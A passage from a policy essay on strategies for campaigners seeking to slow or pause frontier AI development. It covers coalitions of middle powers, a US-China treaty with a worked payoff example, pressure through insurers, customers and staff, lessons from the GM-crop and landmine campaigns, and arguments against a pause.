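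Some advocates of a middle-power coalition have tried to design around this. Under their plan, members would first restrict trade in chips and AI services with outsiders, then impose sanctions and finally isolate violators economically. They would act together so that no member faced retaliation alone. The agreement would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's output and 20% of its people. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea together easily have enough output, but only about 9% of the world's population. In practice the coalition would need India or a large part of Africa and south-east Asia, where governments have their own reasons to want AI. The plan also lets members claim a right of self-defence against the most dangerous research, but countries such as Belgium or Brazil seem very unlikely to use force against a nuclear power over a training run.

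Markets give willing states more influence over companies than over governments. A developer will follow European rules on testing and reporting if complying costs less than losing its European customers. The same pressure won't enforce a ban, because a company can leave the market and keep training at home. Brookings, the American think tank, agrees that middle powers together have large enough markets to exert influence, but thinks their most realistic opportunity is in industrial AI and robotics, where they already have strengths.

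Stigma would probably affect employees and consumers before it affected governments. The stigma against landmines weakened once Ukraine needed them, and a government that thinks AI will decide its security has a stronger motive to ignore stigma. A treaty among willing states is therefore a poor substitute for one that includes the United States and China. Its members could still help prepare for that broader treaty by agreeing on definitions, training inspectors and testing ways to track chips, which the two countries could later adopt.

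The alternative is to start with those two powers. In the 2025 proposal for an international agreement, they lead the coalition, and the agreement is built around verification because they distrust each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that, contrary to what many people think, rivals might accept such an agreement, because a moratorium serves a state's own interest once the state believes losing control would be harmful enough.

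Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values winning the race at +100, losing it at −100, a joint halt at 0 and loss of control at −C. It thinks the race has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control, and that it has a 60% chance of winning otherwise. Racing is then worth 0.9 × (60 − 40) − 0.1C, or 18 − 0.1C, which is negative if C is more than 180. Even the likely winner should therefore prefer a joint halt if it thinks losing control is about twice as bad as losing the race. If it puts the chance of losing control at 1%, losing control has to be about twenty times as bad as losing the race.

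With the same numbers, a government that stops alone while its rival carries on at the same risk gets 0.9 × (−100) − 0.1C, which is 108 points worse than racing, whatever the value of C. Stopping alone makes sense only if the risk of losing control is much lower with one country racing than with two. The argument therefore supports a mutual halt but not a unilateral one.

The outcome then depends on how governments rate the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* points out that the concern went from the fringe to the mainstream in under three years. It cites President Biden's executive order and the network of safety institutes that eleven countries and the EU agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to form. The next president revoked the order, so the trend is less steady than it looks. But in October 2026 a new US government body, the Super Intelligence Force, used its first meeting to commission a report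 on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control. Campaigners may learn more about how Washington rates the risk from that report than from any declaration.

The 2025 review of treaty proposals recommends a conditional treaty, which may be easier to win support for than a halt. Developers above a threshold of computation would submit to audits, and training would stop only if the auditors judged the risk unacceptable. Governments that disagree about the danger could both sign, since each would expect the audits to support its view, and both would have to accept the result.

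### Investors, insurers, customers and staff

Supermarkets took away the market for GM crops by refusing them, at little cost to themselves. Frontier AI companies depend on investors, insurers, customers and staff, but few of these could do the same.

Investors look like the least promising target for campaigners. They bought Anthropic's shares even though its prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan reports that the company's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the close of the first day and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. Nothing suggests that campaigners caused the fall. Patience wrote in September that fear of AI had affected share prices, but shareholders who are afraid sell to others who are less afraid. Pressure on investors would matter more to a company that urgently needed to raise money.

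Insurers are more interesting, because they can refuse AI business and keep the rest. The Decoder reports in *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related risks, and that Berkley's proposed exclusion covered any claim arising from any use of AI. CSIS, a Washington think tank, expects in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that companies will adopt less AI if they can't insure their use of it.

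These exclusions wouldn't do what the supermarkets did, because they fall on the businesses that use AI, and a developer worth a trillion dollars can pay most claims itself. They also concern errors by chatbots and agents, since no insurer could pay out after a catastrophe. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI observatory, argues that insurers should reward careful customers instead of leaving them exposed. Campaigners have good reason to agree, because an insurer that excludes AI stops assessing how dangerous it is. Legislators could require frontier developers to carry insurance, as many countries do for nuclear operators and drivers. A developer that no insurer would cover then couldn't operate.

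A 2026 boycott of ChatGPT hurt one frontier developer by sending its users to another. After OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon that February, a campaign called QuitGPT accused it of letting the military use its models for "killer robots and mass surveillance" (Euronews, 2026). Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use, found that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in one day, 28 February, compared with a usual daily change of about 9%. Over the next few days, uninstalls averaged three times their earlier level. QuitGPT had recommended Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude among the alternatives, and Claude overtook ChatGPT in American downloads.

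That is enough if the aim is to change a particular decision, such as a military contract. It can't slow frontier AI as a whole unless customers have an alternative. People who leave the free version may even save the company money. Corporate customers spend more, but they expect to profit from AI.

Staff are the best target of the four. Few people can train a frontier model, the companies compete for them, and many already share the campaigners' fears. Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI as well as Anthropic, got more attention by resigning than any petition did that year. But when worried people leave, less worried people replace them and the company becomes more reckless, so campaigners should value those who stay and speak. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* was a smaller sacrifice for employees than resigning and left them able to sign again. Laws that protect whistleblowers, as California's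 now does, make it easier to stay and speak. Campaigners should also expect the opportunity to shrink as employees' shares become easier to sell and their savings come to depend on the company's share price.

### Harrison's advice and the railway objection

In his separate 2023 essay on GM crops, Charlie Harrison said he thought AI protesters talked too much about probabilities. Opponents of GM food had attacked a named culprit, Monsanto, with slogans such as "Monsatan", whereas AI protesters tended to blame the arms race or human failure to coordinate, which gave them no specific target to protest against. He advised them to stress injustice, by pointing to executives who admit the danger and carry on, or to a handful of companies deciding for everybody else.

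He also told them to find allies, starting with artists, who have a financial reason to oppose models trained on their work. He compared this to the economists' story of Baptists and bootleggers, who both supported a ban on alcohol, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers for profit. He was more doubtful about groups that fight algorithmic discrimination, because some regarded talk of extinction as industry-funded nonsense. He opposed sabotage of the chip supply, and thought corporate campaigns might win safety policies but would not stop development.

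One critic replied that AI is more like railways than crops. In his view, none of Harrison's cases involved companies that might spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that politicians considered uniquely important for national competitiveness. He thought campaigners should try to make AI look like CFCs by sending politicians to the experts. Governments restricted CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer, once scientists agreed on the danger. If politicians listened to the loudest protesters instead, he argued, companies would easily refute the protesters' weaker claims. Harrison answered that the crop, oil and nuclear industries also had a great deal at stake, and that the public had mobilised against CFCs too.

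Harrison thought in 2023 that the AI lobby was no bigger than the biotechnology lobby had been, and that the movement's main weakness was a lack of political allies. Events since then have partly supported this view. The industry has put nearly $200 million into election funds. But Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future, the largest of these, received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and that funds favouring AI safety had become a major force before the midterm elections. The movement also now has allies in Parliament and Congress.

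The critic's railway comparison is less discouraging than he intended. Nobody stopped the railways, but within months of a collision near Armagh that killed about 80 people in 1889, the British Parliament forced companies to adopt brakes and signalling that inspectors had recommended for years. If AI is like railways, campaigners should have a detailed rule ready for the first serious accident, though the comparison fails if that accident is the catastrophe they want to prevent.

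Harrison's advice on injustice is sound, because a culprit gives people something to demand, but campaigners also need to check that their claims are accurate, which the GM campaign failed to do. Whether his advice on allies works depends on what each ally wants. Artists want payment and a say over their work, and unions want terms on how employers use AI. Allies with modest demands like these tend to leave once they get what they want. Hollywood's writers won limits on AI in their 2023 contract and went back to work without any pause in training AI models.

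People who live near a planned data centre may be able to block it through a local council or ballot, which artists and unions can't do. A minority of European governments held up GM crops in a similar way. Blocking data centres will slow a company only if many places do it at once. A broad coalition is most likely to hold together if it asks for a procedure, such as public approval before a company builds a data centre or trains a frontier model, because each member can support that for its own reasons.

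### How AI campaigns could backfire

The name "killer robots" let opponents say the problem was fictional. "Superintelligence" carried the same risk in 2023, but less now that the American government has put the word in the name of an official body. "Kill switch" is a worse choice because it suggests a single button, and nobody can switch off a model whose files thousands of people have downloaded. A government could pass a kill-switch law that covers only models on the developer's own computers and consider the problem solved.

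The landmine campaign suffered little for overstating a figure, but AI campaigners who do so may not be as lucky, and some have already used the slogan that a 10% chance of extinction is too high. Predictions with dates are riskier still, because the date passes. In June 2023 Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, said that AI could have the power to kill many people within two years, and newspapers presented this as a countdown. A supporter of PauseAI wrote more carefully in 2024 that GPT-5 was very unlikely to end the world, but more likely to kill him than a plane crash. GPT-5's uneventful release did not prove him wrong, but someone who half-remembered the warning would think it had. Campaigners do better to cite what a model did in a test, because that stays true when the next model appears.

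Campaigners against killer robots spent twelve years in a forum where one government could block them. The AI movement has mostly avoided this by working through American states when Congress was stuck. The movement's nearest equivalent to that forum is the series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park, which has produced voluntary declarations and a network of institutes but no binding rule. Governments are about to miss the deadline in the campaign for red lines. Its organisers should decide beforehand what they'll do if governments offer two more years of talks, since the supporters of a killer robots treaty had no other forum ready when that happened.

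Rules can also stay in force after the evidence stops supporting them, and they can favour the largest companies. Europe's GM law did both. AI rules could do the same, because a trillion-dollar company can afford expensive safety tests more easily than a new one. The revenue thresholds in California's and New York's laws spare new companies most of the duties, but they also spare a small developer with a dangerous model. An expiry date would remove outdated rules, but companies could then end useful ones just by blocking renewal. It would be safer to keep the law in force and require the regulator to revise the thresholds on a fixed schedule.

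AI campaigners have more sympathisers inside the industry they target than opponents of Monsanto or landmines had, so they have more to lose by alienating insiders. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". Harsh judgements of a company don't necessarily drive its employees away. Coxon spoke at the protest outside Anthropic's offices two months after leaving the company. Campaigners are more likely to lose insiders by treating every employee of a developer as an enemy, and violence would drive them away fastest.

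The most serious backfire may already have happened. According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so the movement that warned about powerful AI helped to staff one of the leading companies building it. Governments can conclude, as those employees did, that they should control such a dangerous technology themselves. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who called the Bletchley summit, also wanted to dramatically speed up the development of the country's AI capability. Campaigners can reduce this risk by warning about loss of control whenever they describe AI's power, because a country gains nothing by being the first to build a system nobody can control. This argument appeals to self-interest, as the campaign against blinding lasers did, but it fails with a government that trusts its own engineers to keep control.

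### The case that a pause is a mistake

Some people who take catastrophic risk seriously still think a pause is the wrong goal. The simplest reason is that if more capable AI would speed up the discovery of medicines, people will die waiting for those medicines, as children went without Golden Rice. Supporters of the 2025 treaty proposal answer that it would preserve access to today's AI. That protects existing uses, but not cures that nobody has found yet. The loss is real, and campaigners who deny it repeat one of the mistakes of the GM campaign.

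Others worry that chip makers and researchers would keep improving their methods during a pause, so the first company to resume could advance in one large jump instead of gradually. Safety researchers might also learn less without new models to study. Advocates of a pause reply that researchers still can't explain existing models, and that a treaty could limit chips and research as well as training. But those extra limits would turn a simple pause into a large inspection system with intrusive powers.

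A less familiar argument is that pausing the big companies would shift the danger to people nobody is watching. Big developers are few and visible, so a government can inspect them. If an independent researcher found a much cheaper way to build dangerous AI, the best defence might be stronger models run by responsible developers, and a pause would have stopped those models from being built.

Cost limits how soon this could happen. Training GPT-4 cost about $100 million, so an amateur with $10,000 to $100,000 would need methods 1,000 to 10,000 times cheaper. If the cost fell by two-thirds each year, that would take between six and eight and a half years from GPT-4's release in 2023, and longer for anything more powerful. Pausing the largest developers would therefore reduce the danger for some years, while they were its main source, but wouldn't remove it, so campaigners should say what they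 want governments to do in that time.

The objection about rivals is strongest against a country that stops alone, as the invented payoffs showed. It is much weaker against a halt that both great powers can verify, and it hardly applies to a domestic duty to prove safety, because a company can continue once it has the evidence. Someone who thinks a pause is a mistake can therefore still support inspections, incident reports, liability and the work on verification that any later halt would need. Campaigners who ask for those measures as well as a pause keep such people as allies.
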